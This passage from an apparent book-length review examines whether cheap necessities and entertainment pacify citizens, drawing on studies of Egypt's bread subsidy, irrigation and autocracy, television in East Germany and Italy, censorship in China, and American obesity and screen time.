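Ketchley, Eibl and Gunning (2023) argue in *Anti-austerity riots in late developing states* that people with formal jobs rioted over bread more often than the poorest, even though the poorest spend most of their income on food. Egypt's rulers had built their support on these workers by protecting the industries that employed them and giving them welfare that street vendors and casual laborers mostly did without. The workers had come to see this protection and welfare as something the state owed them. Ketchley and colleagues tested the idea by compiling a catalog of Egypt's January 1977 riots from Arabic-language sources, and found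 that these workers were more likely to riot.

This is strong evidence against sedation and fits buying off better, because the people who had received most from the state reacted fastest when it tried to take something away. They may also have reacted fastest because they found it easier to act together, since factory workers already know one another and can all walk out at the same hour. Because Sadat gave in so quickly, we can't tell whether they would have gone on to demand a say in government.

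Egyptians had saved their cheap bread, but Sadat then restricted their freedom to protest for it again. In February he held a referendum on a decree that punished some strikes and demonstrations with hard labor, and according to the official results, almost everyone voted yes.

### How the bread tied the government's hands

Later governments were careful not to repeat Sadat's announcement. They removed foods from the subsidy list a few at a time and let bakers make the loaf smaller. The price of a loaf rose to 5 piasters, a twentieth of a pound, at the end of the 1980s and stayed there for about 35 years. Other prices rose many times over, so the subsidy grew without a vote to increase it. Egypt also became one of the world's largest importers of wheat, so a bad harvest in Russia or a war in Ukraine could raise the subsidy's cost. In 2020 the loaf shrank again, from 110 grams to 90.

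The subsidy was hard to cut because nearly everyone ate the bread and paid the same price for it. When the price went up, millions of people had the same complaint at once, as Romans did when the grain ships were late. Universal access also made the bread almost useless for controlling individuals. Sadat could threaten the whole country's bread, at great risk to himself, but he couldn't take it away from one troublesome family, because anyone could join the line at a bakery and bakers didn't know how their customers voted. Bakeries stayed open to everyone in this way until 2014.

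That began to change in 2014, when President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government brought in electronic cards that entitled each person to five loaves a day. The cards helped stop bakers from selling subsidized flour on the black market. In March 2017 the supply ministry cut the number of loaves that bakers could sell to people who didn't have cards yet, and crowds in Alexandria and Giza blocked roads until the ministry backed down. The cards also let officials decide who got bread. Officials used them to drop better-off families, and in 2024 the government said it would stop the subsidies of people caught stealing electricity. Stealing electricity is a crime, but the same system could also be used to record people's political opinions.

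In June 2024 Egypt's government finally raised the price of a subsidized loaf from 5 piasters to 20. There were no riots like those of 1977. A loaf still cost less than half an American cent, and the state paid more than four-fifths of the cost of making it. By then the government had also banned protests without police approval and imprisoned tens of thousands of its opponents, and the fear this created made it possible to give people less, as in Bahrain.

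### Wittfogel and the control of water

Karl Wittfogel, a German-born historian and former communist who became one of communism's fiercest opponents, argued in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that control of water had produced some of the most oppressive states in history. In dry places such as Egypt and Mesopotamia, farmers depended on canals and dikes too large for any village to build, so officials had to conscript thousands of workers, plan the construction and share out the water. Wittfogel thought this made the officials so powerful that no landowner, church or town could stand up to them. ISET's *Link Between Irrigation and Autocracy* (2015) points out that Adam Smith and Karl Marx had noticed a link between irrigation and strong rulers before him.

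Archaeologists soon found problems with the theory. In southern Mesopotamia, Robert McCormick Adams found that early irrigation was small and local, and that the great canal systems mostly came after powerful states had appeared. If so, despotic rule was more a cause of the large canals than a result of them.

So it isn't enough to check whether countries with a lot of irrigation are less democratic. Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012), in *Irrigation and Autocracy*, looked at where irrigation could have helped farming most, rather than where people had built canals. They used this measure because it depends on climate and geography, which no ruler chose. They then compared places where farming had needed irrigation with places where rain was enough.

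They found that countries whose farming had depended on irrigation score about six points lower today on a 21-point scale of democracy, which is the gap between a fairly solid democracy and a country halfway to dictatorship. They got similar results when they compared regions within the same country. Ola Olsson, an economist who wasn't involved, told ScienceNordic that the findings were compelling and surprising.

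The published version, *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017), gives a different explanation from Wittfogel's. It argues that irrigation helped rich landowners more than state officials. In a dry region, whoever owned the few fields that water could reach also controlled the water, and everybody else had to work for them. These landowners had the means to resist democracy and a strong reason to do so, since poor voters might take their land. As evidence, the paper shows that land ownership is more unequal where farming depended on irrigation, both in modern countries and in premodern societies that ethnographers described.

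The design rules out the possibility that autocrats built the canals, but some other explanations remain. Many dry countries are in the Middle East and North Africa and share a history of Arab and Ottoman rule, and several have oil. Comparing regions within a country helps, because they share much of their history. Still, a dry climate could affect politics in other ways, such as by making trade routes or herding more important, and these effects are difficult to separate over thousands of years.

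Irrigation systems can also run without a despot or a dominant landlord. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described farmers around Valencia, in Spain, who have run their own canals for centuries. They elect officials who share out the water by fixed rules, and a court of farmers meets every Thursday outside the cathedral to settle disputes and fine people who take more than their turn. These farmers need the canals as badly as any Egyptian peasant did, but nobody can cut off a neighbor's water over politics, because the rules set whose turn it is and the people who enforce them need the other farmers' votes to stay in office.

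### What gives a supplier leverage

A supplier can use a necessity to control people if they have nowhere else to get it, if somebody is free to decide who receives it, and if that person can see how they behave.

| | Who could withhold it | What they could see | The alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovation in Singapore | The ruling party, one precinct at a time | Vote totals for small areas | Wait, or buy an expensive private home |
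| Food boxes in Venezuela | Local committees, one household at a time | Who had voted | Almost none in 2017, then shops for people with dollars |
| Bread in Egypt before 2014 | The government, from everyone at once | Nothing about individual customers | Unsubsidized bread at a much higher price |
| Water from a canal | A landowner or official, one farm at a time | Who paid, worked and obeyed | Rain, if enough of it fell |

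The government's discretion over who got what mattered most. Egyptians needed bread at least as much as Singaporeans needed balconies, and the government was the main supplier in both countries. But Singapore's government could favor one precinct over another, while Egypt's couldn't single out groups, so withholding bread would have angered everyone at once. Such discretion is fairly easy to remove, either with a rule that the oldest blocks get lifts first or with a lottery, which some cities use to allocate apartments.

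Monitoring people is getting easier, though it matters less if nobody can act on the information. Goh's party had only vote totals, but twenty years later activists in Caracas could see on one screen whether a person had voted and what benefits they received.

Even if the food in the boxes had cost the government nothing, the committee in Antímano could still have decided who got one. A second supplier would have made residents less dependent on the committee, even if it charged full price, as long as they could afford it.

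## Entertainment television and the internet: effects on politics

If entertainment keeps people quiet, it probably does so by sedation rather than dependence, because a television station can't easily cut off one household the way a neighborhood committee can withhold a family's box of food. People who don't care about politics may watch more television in the first place, so the best evidence comes from natural experiments, such as a hill that blocks a signal, and from trials that give people access at random.

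### East Germans who watched the West

In the 1980s, most East Germans regularly watched West German television. About a tenth of the population couldn't receive it because they lived too far from the transmitters or behind hills. Many of them lived in the district of Dresden, which became known as the "valley of the clueless".

Scholars and Western governments widely assumed that Western broadcasts had weakened communism by showing people how much richer and freer the West was. Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this in *Opium for the Masses*, using a secret survey that an East German youth research institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. The 3,564 respondents, mostly teenagers and young adults, filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and put them in a sealed urn. Among other things, they said how far they believed in Marxism-Leninism, how attached they felt to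 East Germany and whether they agreed with how political power was used there.

People who watched West German television gave nearly the same answers as people who never did. But people who disliked the government were probably keener to watch, which could hide an effect. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used location as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing what people are exposed to. In the Dresden district, 64 percent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent elsewhere. Kern and Hainmueller compared everyone in Dresden with everyone elsewhere, whatever they watched, then scaled up the difference because location determined viewing for only about 62 percent of people.

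Watching West German television raised support for the East German government, the opposite of what most scholars expected. Support rose by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, which Kern and Hainmueller describe as an increase of 11 to 15 percent. They think the reason was escapism. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or clubs, and people watched Western channels mainly for entertainment, which raised their satisfaction with their leisure options by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Reports of crime and unemployment may also have put some viewers off the West, but the evidence for that is weaker.

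The method would fail if people in Dresden were unhappy for some other reason, but the district resembled the others in housing, jobs and health care, and it had voted much like them in 1946, before anyone there had television. A survey from 1984 gave similar results, even when Kern and Hainmueller replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a northeastern town that also had poor reception.

Applications to leave the country also suggest that discontent was greater in places without reception. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception had about 6 new applications a year per 1,000 residents between 1985 and 1988, compared with fewer than 3 in counties with at least partial reception. The comparison covers only 16 counties, but people could lose their jobs for applying, so an application is a more serious sign of discontent than an answer on a questionnaire.

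Yet the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, nine months after the survey ended. Some of the most important demonstrations took place in Leipzig, where people could watch West German television. In a 2011 study, Kern compared similar counties with and without reception and found no difference in how quickly or widely the protests spread. Television seems to have made life in East Germany more bearable without making people willing to defend the government. A slightly more contented public was little help to the government by the autumn of 1989, when Hungary had opened its border to the West and the Soviet Union did not send troops to stop the protests.

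Western television also carried advertisements, which could have frustrated East Germans who couldn't buy the goods. Bursztyn and Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, looked at what people bought after reunification in 1990, when the goods became available. Households in areas that had received Western television didn't spend more overall, but they spent 1.5 percent more on a type of product for each extra minute a day that it had been advertised in the 1980s. The difference had disappeared by 1998. So the advertisements changed what people wanted to buy, with no sign that they made people want to spend more in general. This fits Kern and Hainmueller's finding, although spending after reunification doesn't show how frustrated viewers had felt before it.

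### Happier viewers in West Germany

Entertainment television also made people more satisfied in a country where they could vote. Chadi and Hoffmann (2026), in *Television, health, and happiness*, studied the arrival of commercial channels in West Germany. The first started in 1984, but few homes had cable, and the law did not let companies build their own transmitters, so they had to use the few spare frequencies on public ones. In 1988 a powerful frequency at Wesel, near the Dutch border, brought RTLplus to many people who had only had public television. Its hits included the American crime series *Knight Rider*.

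Chadi and Hoffmann used a national survey repeated every year with the same people. People who could receive the Wesel signal began watching about 1.6 more hours of television a week, on top of roughly 20, and cut their housework by a similar amount. Their life satisfaction rose by 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with people elsewhere. They were no less satisfied with their health and went to the doctor no more often. The gain in life satisfaction was still there in 1992, so it wasn't just due to novelty.

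This gain is surprisingly large for an hour and a half of television, since losing a job typically lowers life satisfaction by 0.5 to 1 point on the same scale. People may have watched more than they admitted, or enjoyed their usual hours more because the programs were better. The main estimate also depends on the area around a single transmitter, but the result holds when Chadi and Hoffmann account for local employment or include areas with weaker signals.

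They also confirm that people who watch a lot of television are less happy on average. But if television itself makes people happier, the likely explanation is that unhappy people watch more of it. This result is awkward for a critic of "circuses", because taking the entertainment away would deprive viewers of something they value. The result doesn't show that viewers became more obedient, since a person can enjoy an evening of television and still vote against the government.

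### Berlusconi's channels in Italy

Silvio Berlusconi was one of the businessmen who tried to get a powerful frequency in West Germany. He failed there but had already succeeded in Italy. Between 1980 and 1984 he put together three national channels, later called Mediaset, by buying competitors and using the transmitters of small local stations. Judges ordered the transmitters confiscated because private networks were not allowed to broadcast nationally. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, overruled them by decree.

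*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compares places that could receive Mediaset's channels by 1985 with places that got them later. In the mid-1980s, Mediaset gave 63 percent of its airtime to light entertainment and 27 percent to films, while RAI, the public broadcaster, gave more than half of its airtime to news and educational programs. Mediaset had no newscasts until 1991, when almost everyone could already receive it, so the early difference between places was in how much entertainment television they could watch.

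Stations preferred to cover large, rich towns, which may have voted differently anyway. Durante and colleagues therefore calculated how strong each town's signal was and how strong it would have been if Italy were flat. They compared towns in the same small area that would have had similar signals on flat land but had different ones because of hills. Towns with stronger signals had not voted differently in the elections from 1976 to 1992. Berlusconi did not decide to enter politics until 1992 or 1993, so he is unlikely to have chosen the transmitters with his own election in mind.

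Berlusconi founded his party, Forza Italia, three months before the March 1994 election, and won. The table shows the estimated effect, in percentage points, of a signal stronger by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the signal varied between towns).

| Election | Forza Italia's share of the vote | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| 1996 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| 2001 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
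| 2006 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| 2008 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| 2013 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The effect of entertainment television on Forza Italia's vote lasted for five elections. Durante and colleagues estimate that without it, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer seats in 1994, out of the 463 it contested directly with its main rival. They assume the lost votes would have gone to that rival.

Early viewers didn't stop voting. Turnout was slightly higher where the signal was stronger, though only the 2013 difference is statistically significant. That year the same towns also voted more heavily for the Five Star Movement, a new party that attacked the whole political class, including Berlusconi. In surveys, people from places with early access were more likely to agree that politicians only wanted their votes, but they were no more conservative about abortion or same-sex couples. The channels seem to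 have made people more open to populists in general rather than to Berlusconi's policies.

The effect on voting came from two groups that watched a lot of television: people who were under 10 in 1985 and people who were 55 or older. The older group became attached to the channels through their entertainment programs and went on to watch Mediaset's news, which favored Berlusconi.

A stronger signal made the younger group about 15 percentage points less likely to say, as adults, that they were interested in politics. The average for all ages was 36 percent. It also made them about 10 points less likely to belong to an association such as a union or party. They did worse on adult tests of arithmetic and reading, though the reading result could be chance. In records of 1.4 million military conscripts, average test scores fell slightly, and the share who scored too low to serve rose by at least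 0.2 percentage points, from a base of 2.4 percent.

This is some of the best evidence that entertainment can weaken people's interest in public affairs. But these people still voted, many for parties that promised to throw out the established politicians. The old governing parties, whose leaders had protected Berlusconi's channels, gained nothing because corruption scandals had destroyed them before 1994. Berlusconi himself benefited most, although at the time he was selling advertising and apparently had no plan to run the country.

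### Television and turnout in the United States

Television reduced voting in the United States. It reached some cities years before others, partly because the government stopped issuing station licenses between 1948 and 1952. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used these differences in timing to estimate that television accounts for between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s.

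When television arrived, people read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics. Turnout fell most in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered in detail and television mostly ignored. Gentzkow attributes this to people switching to a medium with less political news. The effect is close to Tocqueville's fear that citizens would lose the habit of governing themselves through small matters, but it didn't require a ruler who intended it.

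Italians may have reacted differently because they already had public television when Mediaset arrived. Turnout was also much higher in Italy than in the United States, and political parties worked hard to get people to the polls. A fall in political interest doesn't always lead to a fall in voting.

### Free access to foreign news in Beijing

The Chinese government blocks many foreign news sites, but people can get around the block with cheap software. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested the effect of giving this software away. In November 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside the 331 who already used such software and gave a random two-thirds of the others a fast, reliable version for 18 months.

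Only 55 percent of the students who were simply given the software activated it. At the same time, Chen and Yang gave 100 students a free subscription to Youku, a video service similar to Netflix, and 86 percent activated it within a week. Even among students who used the software regularly, fewer than 5 percent often visited foreign news sites. The regular users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly on services such as Google, YouTube and Facebook.

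This looks like Huxley's *Brave New World*, where nobody needs to ban the news because nobody wants it, and Chen and Yang ask in their subtitle whether China is closer to that or to *1984*. A second part of the experiment makes the comparison with Huxley less convincing. Chen and Yang sent some students newsletters about foreign news sites, which made little difference. They then offered $2.50 for a correct answer to each of four quizzes, and students could find the answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students with the software began to read that edition, and many kept reading after the quizzes ended. They spent much more time on it in weeks with important censored stories, such as the Panama Papers, a leak about the hidden wealth of politicians and their families around the world.

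If fear had kept the students away, $2.50 would hardly have overcome it. They weren't especially trusting either, since about 69 percent said at the start that they did not completely trust the central government. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of foreign news because they had never read it. The experiment can't show whether domestic entertainment contributed to this, because the researchers didn't vary how much of it the students had.

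SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a research center at Stanford University, reports that reading the news lowered their trust in the government by 21 percent. It also made them more pessimistic about the economy and 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to protest. Their roommates learned a little from them, but too little for the news to spread far. A government in this position can tolerate some gaps in its censorship as long as most people don't look for uncensored news.

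### Mobile internet and trust in government

Phones have usually made people more critical of their governments. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined maps of the spread of 3G, the first widely used fast mobile internet, with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. Approval of the government fell as 3G arrived, but only where the internet was uncensored. It fell more where the government censored newspapers and television, so people there had more to learn from their phones.

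Phones also offered games, videos and gossip, but these evidently didn't cancel out the bad news. After events such as the Panama Papers, people in areas with 3G became more likely to think their government was corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G raised approval of the government instead. Guriev and colleagues also found that as 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them. Other opposition parties gained nothing, much as in Italy after Mediaset.

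3G tended to reach richer regions first, so some of the link between 3G and lower approval could reflect other changes in those regions. To check this, Guriev and colleagues used lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of mobile networks, and still found that 3G lowered approval.

### When entertainment disappears

East Germans were quick to protest when the government tried to take their television away. After 1961, youth squads from the ruling party tore down hundreds of roof antennas that pointed west, but this was so unpopular that the party soon gave up. In the 1980s, people in areas with poor reception put up illegal satellite dishes. When officials demanded the removal of one that served 4,000 households in Marienberg, there were mass protests. In Weissenberg, the mayor and local party officials asked to keep a dish because residents had become "much more content" and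 had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate.

The ruling party's leaders legalized almost all private dishes in August 1988. Kern and Hainmueller think the leaders had realized that Western television kept people docile, and compare it to bread and circuses. The letter from Weissenberg supports this, though its writers wanted to keep their dish and so had reason to exaggerate. The leaders may instead have given in because fines weren't working and they feared more protests. Either way, they were allowing entertainment that they hadn't made and had spent years trying to stop.

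China's government made a similar mistake when it suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014. Chen and Yang cite research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, who found that the block gave many users a reason to get software that evaded censorship. These users then used the software to visit other blocked websites for the first time, so people who had wanted only to look at photographs gained access to political news as well.

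Giving up social media voluntarily has milder effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users about $100 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 congressional elections. These users became slightly happier and less polarized, but knew less about the news. They were no more or less likely to vote. They also watched more television, which Chadi and Hoffmann suggest may partly explain why they felt better.

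Before the 2020 presidential election, a larger team ran a similar experiment with more than 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram. Deactivating either one for six weeks reduced people's political participation, mainly online, and again did not change turnout. If these platforms had been keeping their users politically passive, deactivation should have made people more active. But a few weeks may be too short to undo years of habit, and most of each user's friends were still on the platform.

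### Calming people or stirring them up

Whether a medium calms people depends partly on what it replaces. In the United States, television replaced newspapers, and people learned less about politics. In East Germany, West German television replaced dull evenings and state programs that people didn't trust, so it improved their lives more than it changed what they knew about their government. Mobile internet brought many people reports of corruption that their newspapers and television had left out. Even a medium that is mostly entertainment can turn people against a government if it also carries damaging news they haven't heard.

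Entertainment television can also affect viewers' satisfaction and their rulers' hold on power in opposite ways. In Italy, where people could vote freely, viewers' loss of interest in politics helped a new leader replace the old ones. East Germans, who had no free vote, expressed their discontent by applying to leave and finally by protesting in the streets. A ruler who relies on entertainment to keep people quiet therefore takes a risk, especially if someone else owns the channels.

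None of these studies tested feeds of short videos, in which software picks each clip for each viewer, or the feeds of AI-generated videos that Meta and OpenAI launched in September 2025. Unlike a television station, the owner of such a feed can change what one person sees without changing it for everyone. In February 2024 Meta stopped recommending political posts to Instagram users from accounts they didn't follow, unless they changed a setting. It reversed the policy in January 2025. Instagram users had no easy way to notice which posts were missing, whereas a television station's whole audience would have seen it drop its news.

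## Cheap food, obesity and screen time in rich countries

In the United States, food and entertainment have become much cheaper since the 1960s, though nobody planned this to pacify the public. If comfort is enough to make people lose interest in politics, Americans should have lost interest by now. People who think Americans have lost interest often conflate three claims: that abundance damages health, that it takes up people's time, and that it removes their political will. The evidence is much stronger for some than for others. Many retired Americans are overweight and watch four hours of television a day, yet still vote in every election.

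### Cheap calories

In 1960 Americans spent an average of 17.0 percent of their disposable income on food, according to a Department of Agriculture release that Agri Marketing reprinted. By 2019 the share was 9.5 percent. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Prices and Spending* (2026) uses a newer series, with slightly different levels, in which the share fell from 10.4 percent in 1997 to 9.7 percent in 2025. Groceries account for all of that fall. Spending on restaurants and other food away from home has grown and now takes a slightly larger share of income than groceries.

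Food is still a large expense for the poorest fifth of households, which spent $5,498 on it in 2024, or 33.0 percent of their income before tax. The richest fifth spent three times as much, but this was only 6.4 percent of their income. The 33.0 percent figure somewhat overstates the burden, because some low-income households are retired people living on savings. Housing and medical care prices have also been rising faster than food prices. So the United States has had cheap food and entertainment, but not cheap necessities in general.

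American farms grow about 15,000 calories of wheat, soy, corn and rice per person per day, according to Kevin Hall, a nutrition scientist who worked at the National Institutes of Health until 2025, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's interview *This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here’s what he eats in a day* (2025). Much of the crop feeds animals, and some becomes biofuel or cheap ingredients such as corn syrup. Hall traces the glut to policies from decades ago, when people feared mass starvation. The policies worked, and the country's food supply now averages 3,902 calories per person per day, including what people throw away, which is by coincidence almost exactly one Roman grain ration.

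### Who became obese

The official obesity figures come from a survey that weighs and measures people instead of asking them their weight and height. *Prevalence of Overweight, Obesity, and Severe Obesity Among Adults* (Fryar, Afful and Saif, 2026) defines obesity as a body mass index of 30 or more, which is about 92 kilograms for someone 1.75 meters tall. Among adults aged 20 to 74, the obesity rate was 13.4 percent in the early 1960s and 15.0 percent in the late 1970s, then rose to 42.8 percent in 2017–18. The latest figure, for August 2021 to August 2023, is 40.8 percent, but the drop is small enough to be chance. Severe obesity, an index of 40 or more, rose from 0.9 to 10.2 percent over the whole period.

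*Obesity and Severe Obesity Prevalence in Adults* (Emmerich, Fryar and colleagues, 2024) reports that adults with at least a bachelor's degree are less likely to be obese than those with less education. The pattern by income differs between women and men. Government researchers led by Cynthia Ogden found that in 2011–14, about 45 percent of women in the poorest households were obese, compared with 30 percent in the richest. Among men, the poorest and the richest had almost the same rate, about 32 percent, and those in the middle had the highest. Poverty may help explain obesity among women, but it can't be the main explanation among men.

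### Why people eat more than they need

The economists David Cutler, Edward Glaeser and Jesse Shapiro argued in *Why Have Americans Become More Obese?* (2003) that Americans gained weight mainly because food took less time to prepare. Making french fries at home means peeling, cutting and frying potatoes and then cleaning up, so people seldom did it. Once factories could peel, cut and freeze the potatoes, fries became the main way Americans ate potatoes. In 1965 married women without jobs spent more than two hours a day cooking and cleaning up, and thirty years later they spent less than half as long.

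Cutler and colleagues calculated that an extra 100 to 150 calories a day would be enough to explain the weight Americans had gained. Most of the extra calories came from snacks rather than bigger meals, which makes sense if food had become easier to get at any moment. Weight rose most in groups that used to do a lot of cooking, such as married women. Cutler and colleagues thought most people were still better off, because the time they saved on cooking mattered more to them than the weight they gained. They made an exception for people who found it very hard to resist food that was always ready.

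Time can't be the whole explanation, because people also overeat when someone else prepares all their meals. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, kept 20 adults in a hospital research unit for four weeks. The participants spent two weeks eating mostly ultra-processed food (industrial products such as packaged muffins, canned ravioli and chips) and two weeks eating unprocessed food, in random order. The meals in both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat, salt and fiber. Each person received twice as much food as they needed and could eat as much or as little as they liked.

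People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, and gained 0.9 kilograms. They lost the same amount on the unprocessed diet. They didn't find the ultra-processed meals any more pleasant, but they ate them faster, perhaps because soft food takes less chewing. The difference shrank to 459 calories a day in the second week, so it may be smaller for people who have eaten this way for years.

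The ultra-processed diet was also cheaper. Its ingredients cost $106 a week for 2,000 calories a day, compared with $151 for the unprocessed diet. For one person, that is about $5,500 a year for the ultra-processed diet and $7,850 for the unprocessed one. The poorest fifth of American households spent about $5,500 on food in 2024, often for more than one person. People can eat unprocessed food for much less if they live on foods like rice and beans, but these take time to cook.

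Later trials suggest that overeating comes from particular features of ultra-processed food rather than from processing itself. Solid food in Hall's ultra-processed diet had about 85 percent more calories per gram, because manufacturers remove water to make food last longer. Early results from his second trial showed a difference of about 1,000 calories a day, according to the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2024). But Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people did not seem to overeat when he gave them ultra-processed food with fewer calories per gram and fewer tempting combinations of fat, sugar and salt. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* compared two almost entirely ultra-processed diets, one designed to be eaten slowly and the other quickly, and found that eating speed affected how much people ate.

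*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025) tested whether an ultra-processed diet has a lasting effect on appetite. Twenty-seven people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on each of two closely matched diets, one of them ultra-processed, then ate freely from a buffet. Overall, the ultra-processed diet made no difference to how much they ate. Those aged 18 to 21 ate more after it, but the researchers treat this as something to investigate further because it comes from only part of a small group.

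The longest of these trials took place in ordinary homes in England. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, delivered free meals to 55 overweight adults who usually got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. Participants spent eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one, both following the government's advice on healthy eating. They lost weight on both, 1.05 percent of their weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2.06 percent on the minimally processed one. But ten people dropped out during the minimally processed diet and none during the ultra-processed one. Participants rated the minimally processed meals worse for flavor and convenience.

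Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, complains that commentators pass over results like these. A trial in Copenhagen also found no significant difference in calories eaten, according to *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*. Louie has a point about selective reporting. For example, *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a review from June 2026, lists LDL ("bad") cholesterol among the measures that improved more on the minimally processed diet in England, but Dicken and colleagues found that it improved more on the ultra-processed one.

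Even so, the trials make it hard to blame obesity on a collapse of willpower. Hall's participants ate hundreds of extra calories but didn't report liking the food more or feeling hungrier. Companies could apparently sell convenient food that doesn't have this effect, so cheap food doesn't have to cause obesity.

### Drugs that reduce appetite

GLP-1 drugs such as Wegovy and Zepbound, which imitate a gut hormone and make people less hungry, have begun to undo some of the damage. *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (Witters, 2026) reports that 15 percent of American adults have tried these drugs for weight loss and 11 percent are taking them now. The obesity rate had risen for decades, but in the same Gallup surveys it fell from 39.9 percent in 2022 to 36.8 percent in 2026, a drop of about 8 million people.

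The ages at which obesity fell suggest that the drugs contributed a lot to the decline, although people reported their own height and weight, and other things could have changed over those four years. By 2025 the obesity rate had fallen by 5.0 percentage points among people aged 50 to 64, 17 percent of whom used the drugs, and by 4.3 points among people in their forties, who used them almost as much, according to Gallup. It had hardly changed among the youngest and oldest adults. Women used the drugs more than men, and their obesity rate fell slightly more, according to Fortune (2025). The official survey can't yet confirm any of this because its latest measurements end in August 2023, before most of these people started treatment.

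Unlike cheap food, weight-loss drugs could give a supplier leverage. Researchers led by Melissa Barber estimated in 2024 that a company could sell a month of semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy and Ozempic, at a profit for less than $5. The American list price of Ozempic was then nearly $1,000. Prices have since come down, but patents still let companies charge far more than the drug costs to make. People also need to keep taking it to keep the weight off. In one large trial, participants who stopped regained two-thirds of their lost weight within a year. An insurer or government that pays for the drug can therefore do real harm by withdrawing it, though nobody seems to have done so to punish people for their politics.

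### Where the time goes

Americans spent half their leisure time watching television in 2025, an average of 2.6 hours out of 5.2 a day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) asked roughly 6,100 people to list everything they had done the day before. This table gives the averages in minutes a day.

| | Television | Games and leisure computer use | Socializing |
|---|---|---|---|
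| Ages 15–19 | 89 | 92 | 38 |
| Ages 20–24 | 124 | 65 | 31 |
| Ages 25–34 | 113 | 55 | 35 |
| Ages 35–44 | 106 | 26 | 35 |
| Ages 45–54 | 136 | 23 | 34 |
| Ages 55–64 | 184 | 16 | 40 |
| Ages 65–74 | 252 | 26 | 33 |
| Ages 75 and over | 266 | 29 | 34 |
| Employed | 119 | 32 | 32 |
| Not employed | 214 | 46 | 39 |

People without jobs have about two and a half more hours of leisure a day than people with jobs. They spend 95 minutes of that extra time watching television, 14 on games and computers, and only 7 on seeing other people. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes people freed from work will spend the time on public life. But many people without jobs are old or ill, and the figures might be different for healthy 35-year-olds who had lost their jobs to machines.

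Between 2015 and 2025, time spent on games and leisure computer use rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day, while time spent socializing fell from 41 to 35. Some of that socializing may have moved into games, since people also talk to friends while they play.

Nobody has a good figure for time spent on phones. The survey records only a person's main activity, so someone who scrolls through videos over lunch is recorded only as eating. EMARKETER's *US Adults Will Spend 12:55 a Day With Media in 2026* (2025) instead counts an hour of using a phone in front of the television as two hours of media, which is how its forecast reaches almost 13 hours a day.

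Even less is known about AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, found that 72 percent of teenagers had tried one and about half used one at least a few times a month. But the survey doesn't show how many hours they spent, or whether they would otherwise have spent that time with friends, watching television or doing nothing much.

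### Video games and young men's work

If entertainment gets good enough, people might work less to enjoy more of it. Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst tested this in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2017). Between 2000 and 2015, American men aged 21 to 30 who weren't full-time students cut their working hours by 12 percent, compared with 8 percent for men aged 31 to 55. Young men also spent much more time on video games.

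Those two facts could mean that games kept men from working, or just that men without work had time for games. To separate the explanations, Aguiar and colleagues first estimated how people divide up extra free time. They found that gaming is a "leisure luxury" for young men, meaning that when their leisure time increases, their gaming time increases by a larger percentage. Even so, gaming had grown more than they would expect from the increase in leisure alone, and they took the excess as a measure of how much games had improved. Finally, they estimated how much less a young man would choose to work because of better games.

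They estimated that improvements in games and other leisure computing since 2004 had reduced young men's working hours by 1.5 to 3.0 percent, or roughly half an hour to an hour a week. This is 38 to 79 percent of the amount by which young men's hours fell more than older men's, but a small part of the total fall in young men's hours. Young men also reported being happier than before, even though they were working less and more of them were living with their parents.

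The method's main weakness is that it treats any unexplained growth in gaming as a sign of better games. The economist Gray Kimbrough has argued that gaming also became more socially acceptable for grown men, which would produce the same growth even if games had not improved. Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney reviewed the causes of falling employment in the United States and gave most weight to imports from China and industrial robots. They thought the evidence on games was too weak to estimate the size of their effect. Young men's employment recovered in the late 2010s, when jobs were plentiful, even though games kept improving.

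Better entertainment may therefore reduce work a little. The effect would probably be larger if people had an income without working, but cash trials are a better test of that. Aguiar and colleagues did not study politics, and a man who replaces an hour of work with an hour of play has as much time to vote as before.

### Did Americans become quieter?

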